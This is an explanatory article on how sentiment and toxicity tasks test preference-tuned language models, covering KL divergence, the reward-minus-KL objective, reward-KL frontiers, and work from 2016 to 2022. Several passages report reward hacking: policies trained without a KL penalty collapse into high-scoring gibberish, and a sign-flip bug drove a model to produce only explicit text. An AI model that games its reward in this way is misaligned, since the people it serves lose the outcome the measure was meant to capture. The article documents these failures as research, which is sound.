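# Sentiment and toxicity tasks as tests of preference-tuned language models: reward against KL divergence from a reference model

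## The task, the reference model and the two quantities measured

Researchers use sentiment and toxicity tasks as small experiments to compare methods for training language models on preferences. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by drawing one token after another. In a sentiment task, researchers train the model to continue a text in a positive tone, and in a toxicity task, to continue it without insults, threats or obscenity. A classifier, a second model trained to label text, scores each continuation, and that score is the reward. A good method produces a high reward while keeping the model close to the one it started as, so researchers report each trained model's average reward and its KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far it has moved.

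The first form of the test dates from 2019 and is still in use. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (September 2026), a paper on controlling which preferences a model expresses, includes a sentiment task on film reviews and plots reward against KL divergence for a GPT-2 model, a type OpenAI released in 2019.

### One film review

*Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a tutorial from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes the film-review task used here as a running example. The model receives the opening words, or prompt, of a real review from the film site IMDB, and a classifier rewards it for continuing the review positively. Suppose the prompt is "This film was".

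The original GPT-2 is a poor starting point because it learned from all kinds of web pages and may not continue the prompt as a review. The first step is therefore supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the desired kind of text. The model card for Hugging Face's *GPT2-IMDB* describes one pass over the IMDB reviews, all joined into a single text file. The resulting model writes negative film reviews as readily as positive ones.

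Researchers now make two identical copies of the model. They freeze one, the reference model, and train the other, the policy. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. Here each action is a token, and the policy is a probability distribution over continuations of the prompt.

The reward can take more than one form. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the classifier's log odds that a review is positive, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". A continuation with a 90% chance of being positive gets a reward of about 2.2, and one with a 99% chance gets about 4.6. If the reward were the probability itself, the two would be nearly equal, at 0.90 and 0.99.

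Some training methods use these numbers directly. Others learn only from preference pairs, each consisting of two continuations of one prompt with one marked as preferred. "This film was a joy from start to finish" and "This film was two hours I will never get back" would make such a pair, with the first preferred. In most work on language models, people choose the preferred continuation, but in the film-review task it is the one with the higher classifier score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drew four continuations for each prompt, which gives six pairs.

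### KL divergence by hand

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, the definition is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where the sum runs over every possible output y. In words: take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and average it over the outputs that the policy itself produces.

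Suppose that only three words could follow "This film was", and that training has shifted the probabilities like this:

| Next word | Reference | Policy | Ratio | ln(ratio) | Policy × ln(ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.099 | 0.659 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.161 |

The last column adds up to 0.498, which is the KL divergence. The term for "dull" is negative because the policy now writes the word less often than the reference model does, but the total is never negative. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

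The order of the two models matters. Averaging over the reference model's outputs instead gives 0.2 · ln(1/3) + 0.5 · ln 5 = 0.585. The gap widens as the policy becomes more extreme. If the policy wrote "great" every time, KL(π || π_ref) would be ln 5, or 1.61, while KL(π_ref || π) would be infinite, because the reference model gives half its probability to a word that the policy never writes. Experiments of this kind use KL(π || π_ref). This order is convenient because training already draws its samples from the policy, but it penalizes the policy only modestly for dropping things that the reference model used to write.

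The divergence is measured in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A divergence of one nat means that the policy's own outputs are, on a geometric average, e ≈ 2.72 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. For example, a policy could simply draw texts from the reference model and discard those outside some chosen class. If a text from the reference model falls in that class with probability p, the filtered policy's divergence is exactly ln(1/p) nats. One nat therefore corresponds to keeping about 37% of the reference model's output, three nats to keeping 5%, and six nats to keeping one text in 400. If half of the reference model's reviews were already positive, keeping only those would give a divergence of just 0.69 nats.

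When a review has more than one word, the probability of the whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios, and the divergences add up as well. Suppose the policy's choice of second word diverges from the reference model's by 0.1 nats after "great", 0.2 after "fine" and 0.7 after "dull". The policy writes those first words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the second word adds 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.19 nats on average. Adding the first word's 0.498 gives a two-word total of 0.688. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) restates the general rule from earlier work: the total divergence is the sum of the next-token divergences at every point in the text, each weighted by how often the policy reaches that point.

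This total is the sequence-level KL, which Rafailov and colleagues reported. It grows with the length of the text. A drift of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 2.4 nats over 24 tokens and 4.8 over 48, so KL values are hard to compare between experiments whose continuations differ in length. Researchers can't sum over every possible text for a real model, so they estimate the total from samples, with an accuracy that depends on the estimator.

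### The objective

Training has to put the two quantities together. The usual objective is to find the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π || π_ref)

with both terms averaged over the prompts. The first term pushes the policy towards continuations that the classifier scores highly, and the second sets a price on leaving the reference model. The coefficient β (beta) is that price, in units of reward per nat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for training on human feedback in general, again with the SFT model as the usual reference.

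The three-word example shows what β does. Suppose the reward is 2 for "great", 0 for "fine" and −2 for "dull". We compare three policies: the unchanged reference model, the policy from the table above, and a policy that always writes "great".

| Candidate | Reward | KL (nats) | Objective at β = 0.5 | at β = 1 | at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
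| Shifted policy | 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −1.49 |
| Always "great" | 2.0 | 1.609 | 1.20 | 0.39 | −6.05 |

The one-word policy scores best at β = 0.5, and the shifted policy scores best at β = 1. At β = 5, the unchanged reference model beats both. The rewards are the same in every column, so the ranking changes only because a larger β penalizes KL divergence from the reference model more heavily.

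In practice a training program works on one sampled text at a time. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward r of each continuation with r − β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], whose average is the objective above. They maximised it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Many programs also divide the penalty among the tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this arrangement, in which each token carries its own share of the penalty and the score for the whole text arrives at the last token. At β = 1 the token "great" in the example loses 1.099, while "dull" gains 1.609 because the policy has become less likely to write it than the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO (direct preference optimisation), which aims at the same objective using preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

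### Why penalise drift at all

Training a model to write positive reviews, for example, often includes a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. Researchers usually give three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the text fluent, it keeps the policy where the reward is reliable, and it preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, remarked that the penalty was popular but that the motivation for it was "not widely understood".

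Fluency matters most in tasks like the film reviews, because a sentiment classifier measures only tone, and a string of praise words with no grammar may score very well. The reference model assigns such a string a low probability, so writing it adds many nats to the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term even when people supplied the judgments. They asked their labellers only about style, left coherence and staying on topic to the KL term, and called that term part of the definition of the task.

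How reliable a score is depends on the text the scoring model was trained on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model, a model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, and used the KL penalty to keep the policy's summaries close to the kind of text in the reward model's training data. A high score on text far from that data may mean nothing. In the film-review task, the reward is by definition whatever the classifier returns, so the score cannot be wrong as a reward, though it can still be a wrong measure of whether a review is positive.

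Variety matters even when the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues showed that maximising expected reward alone leads to a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie for first place. Better exploration does not prevent this, because any probability on a lower-scoring text reduces the average reward. Korbak and colleagues saw value in the full distribution even for tasks such as summarisation, where a user may need only one output, because the distribution allows a measure of the model's uncertainty and the single most probable output is often poor.

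A little algebra shows how one penalty can serve both fluency and variety. KL divergence splits into two parts:

−β · KL(π || π_ref) = β · (entropy of π) + β · (average of ln π_ref(y) over the policy's outputs)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the first part favours a policy that spreads probability over many continuations. The second part favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability, which for a model trained on real reviews means text that reads like a review. Neither part guarantees such output, because at a low enough β the policy that always writes "great" still scores highest, as the table showed.

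### Reading a plot of reward against KL

The standard figure plots each model as a point, with KL divergence from the reference model on the horizontal axis and average reward from the classifier on the vertical axis. The reference model is at the left edge, at zero nats. The three candidates above would be at (0, −0.6), (0.50, 1.0) and (1.61, 2.0). Reward rises by 1.6 over the first 0.5 nats but by only 1.0 over the next 1.1.

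Suppose we have three models from full-length runs, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Model A earns 0.90 at 3 nats, model B earns 0.95 at 12 nats, and model C earns 0.85 at 5 nats. A is better than C because it has a higher reward and a lower KL divergence. We can't rank A and B from the plot, because B has a higher reward but also four times the KL divergence. A's training method might have reached 0.95 well before 12 nats with a smaller β.

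Reward alone therefore cannot rank two models or two methods. How far a model drifts from the reference depends largely on the choice of β, and lowering β can increase the reward. Using the same β for both methods does not ensure that they drift equally far. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to steer each run to a chosen KL.

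A fair comparison of two methods compares their reward–KL frontiers, where a method's frontier is the highest reward its models reach at each level of KL divergence. Researchers train the same method many times with different values of β, or of whatever setting controls how far the model moves from the reference, and often measure each run at several stages. They plot all the points and keep those for which no other point has both higher reward and lower KL divergence. If one method's frontier lies above another's at every KL value, the first is the better optimiser on that task. If the frontiers cross, which method is better depends on how much KL divergence is acceptable.

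A reward-KL frontier drawn from a finite set of runs shows only the best results among those runs. Extra runs can raise the frontier but never lower it, so a method that has been tuned more has an advantage. The horizontal axis, KL divergence, measures how much a model has drifted from the reference model but not what kind of drift occurred, so a four-nat shift towards a warmer tone has the same position on that axis as a four-nat shift towards broken grammar.

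### Why researchers like these tasks

The main attraction of these tasks is that the reward is known. Ziegler and colleagues called their sentiment task a "controlled setting" for this reason. A known reward also lets researchers compute the highest reward that any policy could reach at each KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues could draw a frontier for film reviews because they had defined the classifier's score as the true reward. They had no such function for summaries and dialogue, so they used GPT-4, a much larger language model, to judge which of two answers was better.

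The labels also cost almost nothing. For their film-review task, Rafailov and colleagues drew continuations for 25,000 prompts, and six pairs per prompt gave 150,000 preference pairs with no human labour. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, which required hiring labellers, training them and continuously checking agreement. A fixed classifier also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas two researchers judging the same pair in the summary project agreed 73% of the time.

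The runs are also small. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the summary models of Stiennon and colleagues have 1.3 and 6.7 billion. The model card for Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-pos*, a policy trained on the film-review task, lists 100 optimisation steps on batches of 256 texts, or 25,600 samples. A frontier requires dozens of trained models, and few research groups could afford that many runs at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

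## 2019: a sentiment task with a known reward and a computable best curve

An early use of this KL penalty was in music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs. The network wrote dull tunes, and 63% of its notes fell in passages that repeated one note too often. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules of music theory, such as staying in key and resolving large leaps. They then froze one copy of the network and trained another to maximise

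expected reward / c − KL(policy || frozen copy)

Multiplying through by c gives the objective from the film-review example, with c in place of β. All three versions of the method almost eliminated the repeated notes, and listeners in a test preferred the new melodies to the original network's.

In a control run, Jaques and colleagues left the frozen copy out of the objective and trained on the music rules alone. The notes in the resulting melodies had an average log probability of −3.65 under the original network, or a probability of about 0.026 per note. That is about what random choice among the network's 38 options at each step would give. All three versions that kept the original probabilities in the objective stayed above that level.

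In a second experiment in the same paper, the network wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules, and it could score well by repeating "N" or writing an endless chain of carbon atoms. The researchers had to patch the reward by hand. Even then, the model tended to write simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because carbon was already common under the original network. A KL penalty does little to prevent bad outputs that are already likely under the reference model.

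Sentiment first appeared in these tests as part of a reward for chatbots. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) rewarded a chatbot for asking questions and for signs that its human partner was enjoying the conversation, including positive sentiment in the person's replies. Without a KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question at every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. People who chatted with the bots rated them on five seven-point scales, and the penalised versions totalled 14.0 to 14.7 points, against 10.6 to 11.9 for the others. According to a footnote, the penalised chatbots drew more positive reactions than the original model but did not beat it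 on rated quality. The penalty had therefore mostly preserved quality that the original model already had.

### The mock sentiment task

Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty from both projects. They wanted to train GPT-2 on human judgments, and they first tested the method on a reward they could compute. They called this the "mock" sentiment task because a classifier replaced the human labeller.

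The prompt is an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from the BookCorpus book collection, and the policy adds 24 tokens. The reference model is a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters after supervised fine-tuning on the same collection. Ziegler and colleagues sharpened its distribution by dividing its raw token scores by 0.7 (a "temperature" of 0.7), which makes likely tokens even more likely. They measured KL divergence from this sharpened model, so the sharpening itself doesn't count toward a policy's divergence.

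The reward is the log odds that a text is positive, according to a small classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon product reviews. The classifier scores the excerpt and the continuation together, so a gloomy excerpt lowers the reward whatever the policy writes next. The policy can therefore learn only from differences in reward between continuations of the same excerpt.

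Ziegler and colleagues used the task to find out how many human answers their method would need. They simulated a labeller who always picks the continuation with the higher classifier score, trained a reward model on those choices, and then trained the policy on the reward model. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated answers, the policy got nearly as much classifier reward as one trained directly on the classifier. They compared the two at a fixed drift of 8 nats, with five random seeds.

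### Holding the drift at a target

Fixing the drift takes some machinery, because β alone does not determine it. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that works like a thermostat. At each update it computes the relative error

e = (current KL − target KL) / target KL

limits e to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e.

Suppose the target KL is 8 nats and the policy is at 8.8. The relative error is 0.1, so β rises by 1%. If the policy is at 12 nats, the error is 0.5, but the controller caps it at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. β can't change by more than 2% per step in either direction, so doubling it takes 35 consecutive steps at that limit. This slow response keeps one noisy KL measurement from disrupting training.

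Under this controller, β changes during a run. The researcher chooses the target KL divergence, which sets the run's position on the horizontal axis, and training determines only the reward. This makes it easy to compare two methods at the same KL divergence, though a full curve still requires one run per target.

### The best policy for a given β

A known reward has a further advantage, which is that we can write down the best policy exactly. For a given prompt it is

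π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of continuation y, and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all continuations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A small β makes the factors more extreme. DPO, which came four years later, rests on the same formula.

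The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on AI agents, still includes a version of it in an appendix. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z

Now put this into the objective, expected reward − β · KL(π || π_ref), for an arbitrary policy π. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what is left is

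objective = β · ln Z − β · KL(π || π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π and π* are the same. So π* is the unique best policy, and β · ln Z is the best value any training method can reach.

We can check this on the three-word example, where the rewards are 2 for "great", 0 for "fine" and −2 for "dull". At β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 by exp(reward/β) gives 1.478, 0.3 and 0.068. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 1.846, gives a policy that writes "great" 80% of the time, "fine" 16% and "dull" 4%. Its reward is 1.53 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.92 nats, so its objective is 0.61. The objective is 0.50 for the shifted policy from the earlier table and 0.39 for the policy that always writes "great".

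As β varies, the points for π* trace the best possible curve of reward against KL. Its slope at each point is β. If switching from π* to another policy gained more than β in reward per extra nat of KL, π* would not be the best policy for that β. Since β decreases as KL increases, the curve is steep at first and then flattens.

### A case with two outcomes

How much drift should a positive tone cost? The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Ziegler and colleagues. Suppose that half of the reference model's continuations are positive, and that the reward is 1 for a positive continuation and 0 for a negative one. A policy that writes positive continuations with probability q has a divergence of at least

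q · ln(q/0.5) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/0.5)

For q = 0.9 this is 0.9 · 0.588 − 0.1 · 1.609 = 0.37 nats.

| Share positive | Least possible KL (nats) | β at which this policy is best |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | infinite |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0 |

These are the minimum KL divergences, and a policy reaches them only if it leaves the relative probabilities unchanged within the positive continuations and within the negative ones. Any other change, such as more frequent exclamation marks, adds divergence without adding reward. The last ten percentage points add 0.32 nats, nearly as much as the first forty. No positive β brings the policy to 100% positive text, because a small enough share of negative text always lowers the KL penalty by more than it lowers the reward.

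Limiting output to the positive half of reference texts takes only 0.69 nats of drift, but the reward of Ziegler and colleagues can keep rising beyond that because log odds have no upper limit. A mildly positive continuation scores lower than a warm one, and a warm one scores lower than a gushing one. A drift of 8 nats is as selective as keeping about one reference text in 3,000, so a policy that uses it well can write text far more positive than the positive half as a whole.

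### Estimating the best curve by reweighting

The formula for π* requires a sum over every possible 24-token continuation, which no computer can carry out, so Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of π*. For a given prompt and β, they drew many continuations from the reference model, scored them, and averaged the scores with weights proportional to exp(r/β). This weighting approximates sampling from π* without any training.

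Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four samples have rewards of −2, 0, 1 and 3, which average 0.5. At β = 1 their weights are 0.6%, 4.2%, 11.4% and 83.9%, and the weighted average reward is 2.62. The same weights also give an estimate of the divergence, since KL(π* || π_ref) equals the expected reward under π* divided by β, minus ln Z. Here the estimate is 2.62 − 1.79 = 0.83 nats. We can recompute the weights for each β without drawing new samples, so one set of scored samples gives a whole curve.

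Ziegler and colleagues plotted PPO's results against this curve. After training on 2 million continuations, as in their main experiments, the policies fell well short of the best possible reward, but longer training mostly closed the gap.

By the proof above, that gap in reward equals β · KL(π || π*) when a policy π has the same KL divergence from the reference model as π*. Part of π's divergence comes from changes that the classifier does not reward. Since more training helped so much, the gap was mostly due to unfinished optimisation. That is reassuring about PPO, although the evidence comes from one task and one small model. It also makes methods harder to compare, because the height of a method's curve depends on how long the researcher trained the model.

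The estimate is unreliable at high KL. With the same four samples and β lowered to 0.25, the continuation with reward 3 holds 99.97% of the weight, so the estimated reward is about 3 and the estimated divergence is 1.38 nats. Lowering β further barely changes either estimate. With n samples, the estimated divergence can never exceed ln n, which is 1.39 nats for four samples, because reweighting can at most put all the weight on one sample. If one continuation in a thousand would score 8, four samples will almost certainly not include one.

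Estimating the best policy takes at least 3,000 samples per prompt at a KL divergence of 8 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats, and nearly 500 million at 20 nats. A reliable average needs many more. PPO does not face this limit, because it draws its samples from the policy as the policy improves. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, PPO's reward therefore kept rising at KL values where estimating the best policy required too many samples. At those values, their plot does not show how far PPO fell short of the best possible reward.

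### Training without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues also ran the mock task with no KL penalty. The policy reached an average score of about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of a positive review under the classifier. The published samples for three different excerpts are all the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

Reward maximisation should in theory produce this collapse onto a single high-scoring text. The result also shows that the classifier does not distinguish sentences from other strings of words, as expected given that it was trained only on real reviews.

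In a second run, Ziegler and colleagues tested a partial remedy. They kept only a reward for entropy, the part of the KL penalty that favours variety, and dropped the reference model. The policy again averaged a reward of about +8. Its samples now differed from one another, but they were still gibberish, and "Love this ride instantly" kept recurring. A policy can easily produce varied gibberish because there are vastly more nonsense strings than sentences, so it needs the reference model's probabilities to keep the text readable.

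In a separate run on human labels, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Normally that would have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run, so they found the problem only after it had finished.

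### Labellers against the classifier

After the method worked on the mock reward, Ziegler and colleagues tried it with human judgments. Labellers saw an excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices, then used it to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, adjusting β to hold the KL divergence from the original model at 10 nats. Labellers preferred the result to the original model's text 88% of the time. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the same figure.

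The comparison with the model trained on the Amazon classifier is more relevant here. The model trained on human choices beat it in 77% of cases, on 1,024 excerpts with three labellers voting on each. The samples suggest that this is because the classifier-trained model wrote positive sentences that sound like a satisfied customer's review, while the labellers had instructions to consider the mood of the characters and the narrator. One excerpt ends with a character named Ailia getting calmly to her feet in front of a man named Gunnar. The classifier-trained model has a character declare, "I love this. I love this whole room." The human-trained model has Gunnar smile at Ailia and wait for her to smile back. In another sample, the classifier-trained model breaks off the story to recommend it: "I love that story. You should read it again."

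I would not read the 77% as a clean measurement of the classifier's error. The judges came from the same pool of workers as the training labellers, which gave the human-trained model an advantage. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a model can learn the quirks of its labellers. The judgments are also noisy. Two of the researchers, looking at the same four continuations, agreed on the best one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Still, a classifier that captured what labellers meant by a happy continuation should not have lost three times out of four, and the same doubt later arose about toxicity classifiers.

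### The best policy as a Bayesian posterior

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues reinterpreted the formula for π* as Bayesian inference. This method starts with a prior, the probabilities we assign to hypotheses before seeing some evidence. We multiply each probability by how well its hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescale the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The formula has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the fit to the evidence. On this view, training updates the probabilities the reference model assigns to texts rather than searching for the best text.

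The reading is most literal when the reward is a log probability. Suppose r(y) is the log probability that a review y is positive, and β = 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's reviews given that they are positive. We could sample from π* by generating reviews with the reference model and keeping each review y with probability exp(r(y)). *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty (large β) produces a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the evidence as close to certain.

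The log odds that Ziegler and colleagues used as the reward behave quite differently from a log probability. At β = 1, a review with a 99% chance of being positive gets 11 times the weight of one with a 90% chance if the reward is the log odds, but only 1.1 times the weight if it is the log probability. The derivation of Korbak and colleagues still holds for any reward with a maximum, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves π* unchanged. But the "evidence" is then much stronger than the statement that the review is positive, and the reward still favours more gushing text long after every review is positive.

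For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. Training can fail at either step independently, and both failures occurred in the 2019 experiments. PPO fell short of the best curve because it had not reached the target, and more training mostly closed the gap. The 77% result came from a flaw in the target itself, which more training on the same classifier would not have fixed. A plot of reward against KL can show only the failure to reach the target, because neither axis measures whether the reward is right.

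Korbak and colleagues went further and argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They observed that it collapses without a KL term, whereas methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well even when they are not reinforcement learning. They pointed to one that minimises the divergence in the reverse order, KL(π* || π), and gets comparable results. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), added that including the KL penalty in the reward makes the reward depend on the policy's parameters, unlike an ordinary reinforcement-learning reward.

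I find it more useful to separate the target from the training than to argue over the name. The two descriptions have the same optimum, and PPO takes the same steps under either. The success of other methods shows that reinforcement learning is unnecessary here, but not that it is inadequate.

Korbak and colleagues also conceded that their view gives little help in choosing settings such as β and does not explain why, in larger experiments, reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The formula for π* does explain the start of such a curve. In the two-outcome case, raising the positive share from 50% to 50% + d produces a KL divergence of about 2d² nats when d is small, so the gain grows as the square root of the divergence. The formula alone does not explain why a real training run would keep to that pattern far from the reference model.

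## From 2020: toxicity reduction as a second test

The second standard test rewards a model for avoiding toxic text. It grew out of *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that measures how often language models continue them with insults, threats or obscenity. Within two years, other researchers were training models on the same prompts, using a toxicity classifier to compute the reward.

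### Choosing the prompts

The sentences come from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Gehman and colleagues scored them with Perspective API, a Google service that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, because only 2.1% of the documents in the corpus score 0.5 or higher and a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences.

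RealToxicityPrompts split each sentence in two, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored both halves for toxicity. The set has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, averaging about 12 tokens. Half of the full sentences had scored above 0.5, but only 22% of the prompts did, because the offensive words are usually in only one half of a sentence. The mix is artificial, so researchers normally report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

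Gehman and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with their own ratings. The correlation was 0.83 on 100 web documents but only 0.65 on 100 texts written by GPT-2. The score may therefore be less reliable as a reward, since a reward classifier scores only machine-written text.

### The worst of 25 continuations

For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and only the highest toxicity score counts. Gehman and colleagues summarised these maxima in two ways:

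- Expected maximum toxicity is the average of the highest scores over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which the highest score is at least 0.5.

The two can rank models differently. Here is an invented case with four prompts:

| | Model A's highest score | Model B's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
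| Prompt 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Toxicity probability | 25% | 75% |

Model A is worse on the first measure because its one toxic continuation scores very high, while Model B is worse on the second because three of its maxima are just above the threshold. Lowering all of B's scores by 0.06 would reduce its toxicity probability from 75% to zero, although readers would hardly notice the change.

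On non-toxic prompts, the smallest GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. Even a model writing in the style of Wikipedia produced toxic text for 44% of the non-toxic prompts.

These numbers depend heavily on how many continuations the model generates per prompt. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state at each step, had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, 0.17. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, so they generated only 10 per prompt. With 25, its toxicity probability could have been anywhere from 0.17 to 0.37. The second-best method, which continued GPT-2's training on non-toxic documents, scored 0.23 with 25 continuations, so PPLM may have ranked first only because it generated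 fewer.

### A rare outcome

A toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that half of GPT-2's continuations are toxic. If every continuation has the same chance p of being toxic, then

1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.48

which gives p = 2.6%. In reality some prompts are much worse than others, and that pushes the average rate above 2.6%, but for most harmless prompts a toxic continuation is a rare event. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a much larger language model from Google, reported the same pattern: even after a prompt with low toxicity, some continuation was very likely to be toxic. It added that one toxic suggestion in a hundred would already be a serious problem for many applications.

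Sentiment is different, because a reference model writes positive and negative text about equally often. This has several consequences for the test.

Models with the same average toxicity can differ widely on measures based on the most toxic continuation for each prompt. Suppose two models each write 25 continuations for each of 100 prompts, and each produces 25 toxic texts. If the first model writes all of them for a single prompt and the second writes one for each of 25 prompts, their toxicity probabilities are 1% and 25%. Their average toxicity is the same, so reinforcement learning, which maximises an average, does not favour either model, even though their benchmark scores are far apart.

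Harmless prompts also give the model few toxic continuations to learn from. If 2.6% of continuations are toxic, a batch of 256 would contain about seven, compared with 128 negative ones in a balanced sentiment task. Toxic prompts help because they produce more examples of what to avoid.

Removing the toxic text should require very little KL divergence from the reference model. Discarding the toxic 2.6% of the reference model's continuations and keeping the rest gives a divergence of ln(1/0.974), or 0.026 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for discarding the negative half of its film reviews. The toxicity figure is a lower bound because it treats all prompts alike, but it is far below the several nats that training runs typically reach. Most of the divergence in those runs must come from something else, such as making harmless text score as even more harmless, or changes that the classifier does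 not reward.

### The classifier's score as a reward

Turning the benchmark into a training task requires changing only the classifier's reward in the sentiment set-up, so that less toxic texts receive a higher reward. The KL penalty stays the same.

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, used PPO to reduce toxicity in the smallest GPT-2. They built their own classifier because existing ones tend to overrate the toxicity of any text that mentions a minority group. They trained it on a public collection of 1.8 million online comments, both to predict toxicity and to identify which groups a comment mentioned. Adding the identification tasks raised its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.77 to 0.89.

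As in the 2019 sentiment runs, the KL penalty was adjusted during training to keep the divergence near a target, here 18 nats. This target is loose, since over continuations of at most 20 tokens it comes to at least 0.9 nats per token, compared with 0.33 for the 8-nat target of Ziegler and colleagues. A divergence of 18 nats is as selective as keeping one in 66 million of the reference model's texts.

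Faal and colleagues tested the tuned model on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts, generating 20 continuations per prompt and scoring them with Perspective API. Because the reward came from a different classifier, a policy that had only learned the quirks of its reward would be less likely to score well.

| | GPT-2 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts: expected maximum toxicity | 0.642 | 0.174 |
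| Toxic prompts: toxicity probability | 0.700 | 0.040 |
| Non-toxic prompts: expected maximum toxicity | 0.357 | 0.118 |
| Non-toxic prompts: toxicity probability | 0.234 | 0.005 |

The gains are large, but the results tables omit the KL divergence that the policy reached, so the results cannot be placed on a reward–KL plot. The baseline is also hard to reconcile with the original benchmark, where Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.48 for a GPT-2 of the same size on non-toxic prompts. Faal and colleagues found 0.234. They drew 20 continuations instead of 25, but that can lower the original figure by at most a fifth, to 0.38. Whatever the cause, using a model and benchmark with the same names does not make two papers' absolute toxicity numbers comparable.

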